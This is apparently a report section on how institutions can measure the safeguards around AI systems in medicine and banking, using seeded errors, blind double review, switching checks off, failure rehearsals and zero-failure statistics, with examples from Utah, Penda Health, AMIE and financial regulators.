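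The pilot has no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether 91% agreement is good. Two physicians might disagree about renewals just as often. The figure also reflects several safeguards. If the state removed the most difficult drugs from the list, or the AI handed over more doubtful cases, agreement would probably rise even if the AI's judgement did not improve.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately. It warned that patients whose prescriptions are renewed without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, which five months of agreement figures could not reveal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records. If neither the AI nor the reviewing physician has these records, both can miss the same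 abnormal test result, which would be a common-cause failure.

Utah has nevertheless expanded its experiment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists further pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

### Planting errors in daily work

An institution can also use seeded errors to measure its own safeguards. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A hospital might change the dose in some generated letters before they reach the automated check, and record which safeguard catches each error. The reviewer then sees only the seeded errors that the check missed, as happens with real errors.

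As in the proposed trial of labels, software has to hold back every seeded letter. The hospital also has to remove the wrong dose from any summary or document store that received a copy, or the model might retrieve it later for a real patient.

Suppose 40 seeded errors get past the check and the nurses catch 14 of them, or 35%. With so few errors, the true catch rate could be quite different. The Wilson method gives a range for it:

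(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.35, n is 40, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range is roughly 22% to 50%. If 80 real errors per 10,000 letters reach the nurses, about 40 to 62 could get through.

To narrow the range to about five percentage points either side, the hospital would need around 350 seeded errors that reach the nurses. At one per 100 letters, that would take 35,000 letters. Seeding errors more often would be faster but could make nurses unusually careful. The hospital can only plant kinds of error that someone thought of in advance, however many it plants.

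### Handling a sample twice

Blind double handling can find errors that nobody anticipated. The institution gives a random sample of cases to a second person, who works from the original documents without seeing the model's draft or the first decision. Someone else then compares the two results without knowing which is which.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a related design at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading a language model's feedback. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and assessed the plans without knowing which ones were written after the feedback. The physicians could notice symptoms that the health worker had not written down, which the raters in the first Penda study could not. The researchers also used laboratory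 tests for common conditions.

When two people disagree about a case, either may be wrong, so a third person has to decide. Both may also miss the same error. If they work independently, the overlap between the errors they find can be used to estimate the total. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a sample and another finds 15, including 10 of the first reviewer's 20. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so her 15 are probably about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, so about 5 remain. If the same errors are hard for both reviewers to find, the true total is higher.

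Double handling takes a lot of time for each error it finds when errors are rare. A random sample of 1,000 released letters from the invented hospital would contain only about seven harmful errors, and handling the sample would take 167 hours at ten minutes a letter. The hospital could instead sample more heavily from risky letters, such as those about blood thinners, and adjust for this when it calculates the overall error rate.

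### Switching one safeguard off

To learn how much one safeguard contributes, an institution can compare randomly chosen cases with and without it. The invented hospital would get these results:

| Safeguards in use | Harmful errors released per 10,000 letters |
|---|---|
| Automated check and nurse | 70 |
| Nurse only | 130 |
| Automated check only | 80 |

Removing the check adds 60 errors and removing the nurse adds only ten, although she would catch 70 if tested on her own.

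In Penda's comparison group, the software hid its warnings from clinicians but kept recording them, which shows that a warning can be switched off without losing the data. But hiding warnings can endanger patients. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the hidden warnings had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues report that reviewers judged the death potentially preventable if the clinician had seen and followed the warnings.

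A hospital can avoid this risk with letters because they do not have to go out immediately. It can hide the check's flags while the nurse reviews a letter, then act on them before sending it. This shows the hospital what the nurse would have caught alone, while both safeguards still protect the patient. For urgent decisions, someone independent should watch the hidden flags and have the power to intervene.

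### Rehearsing failures

Some faults appear only in daily use. At Penda, warnings became much slower when many clinicians used the tool at once, a problem that testing before launch had not revealed. In the first month, an infant with low oxygen died although the software had produced several red warnings. Red warnings did not display reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the later trial, a configuration error gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool.

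A rehearsal should therefore cover failures of the safeguards as well as of the model. Staff notice when a model goes down because the drafts stop, but when an automated check fails silently, the letters keep going out and look the same as before. The hospital could switch off the check for a few hours, hold every letter for later inspection, and measure how long it takes someone to notice. When rehearsing a model outage, it should measure how many urgent cases get an answer in time and how many deliberately planted errors the backup lets through.

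### Following up overrides

In the Penda trial, Agweyu and colleagues had an expert panel review 1,000 red warnings and clinicians' responses to them. The panel judged 92% of the warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully and 57.3% partly, and rejected 23.2%.

The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians followed the warning fully in 195 cases, so at least 521 of the unjustified responses were among the other 805. The main problem here was that clinicians ignored good advice, and a reminder to be sceptical of AI could have made it worse.

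Complaints and follow-up calls are a poor substitute for this kind of review. In the first Penda study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Some patients may have been satisfied because they got the drug they wanted. A clinic that treated few complaints or return visits as a sign of good care could reward unnecessary prescriptions.

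### What a test without failures proves

A system can pass a test without a single failure and still fail regularly in use. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate consistent with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
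|---|---|
| 100, as in AMIE's real conversations | 3.0% |
| 250, as in Utah's review of one class of medication | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

AMIE's result is therefore consistent with about one conversation in 34 needing to be stopped. In Utah, even a perfect result for a class of medication would be consistent with three bad renewals in every 250 once physicians stopped reviewing them.

The calculation assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they notice only 35% of failures, finding none in 3,000 cases means that the rate is probably below 0.29%. The test cases also have to resemble future ones. If the supplier updates the model, the institution may have to start counting again.

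Showing that one system is safer than another usually takes many more cases. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as hospitalisation and death might take more than 100,000 patients. A single hospital rarely has that many, so it needs seeded errors and expert reviews to detect problems before they cause harm.

### What oversight costs

The model can cost far less than the staff time a safeguard requires. In the Penda trial, the model cost an average of 0.04 US dollars per patient, or about 16,000 dollars a year for Penda's 400,000 annual visits. In the first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. The tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, or roughly 48 extra minutes of clinician time per treatment error prevented, although that time also helped prevent other errors. In the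 trial, visits lasted 11 minutes in both groups, possibly because Penda did not press clinicians to act on the warnings.

Approval also takes a substantial share of the time it is meant to save. Vedadi and colleagues found that a physician took about 60% as long to review AMIE's work as physicians in an earlier study had taken to do a full consultation by text. The estimate is rough because it compares two separate studies. Google also has a commercial interest in showing that oversight is practical, as OpenAI does in the first Penda study.

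### Where supervisors stand

Some financial supervisors doubt that institutions should rely so heavily on human review. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important than human review. The results from AMIE and from experiments with planted errors support their doubts. Accountability gives a bank a reason to find its errors, but the bank still needs a way to find them.

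The European Banking Authority puts more emphasis on human checks and wants them at several points in a process, though it does not expect a person to approve everything. Alain Otaegui, one of its policy experts, said in a Bloomberg report republished by The Business Times that banks already automate much of their fraud detection and identity checking, but should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". A person on the loop monitors the process and can step in, but does not have to act before each decision takes effect, as a person in the loop does. The authority has been meeting national supervisors to ensure that banks provide enough oversight. Banks may find this harder as they cut staff. HSBC, for example, is considering about 20,000 job cuts on the assumption that AI will let it shrink its middle and back offices, where employees do much of the checking.

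Singapore has tied oversight more closely to risk. In November 2025, its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines that would have institutions list their uses of AI and assess each by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. In January 2026, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

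In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get changes made. A bank could apply this principle to a language model with several safeguards by having its internal auditors choose which errors to plant in the test and keep the list secret from both the reviewers and the team that built the system.
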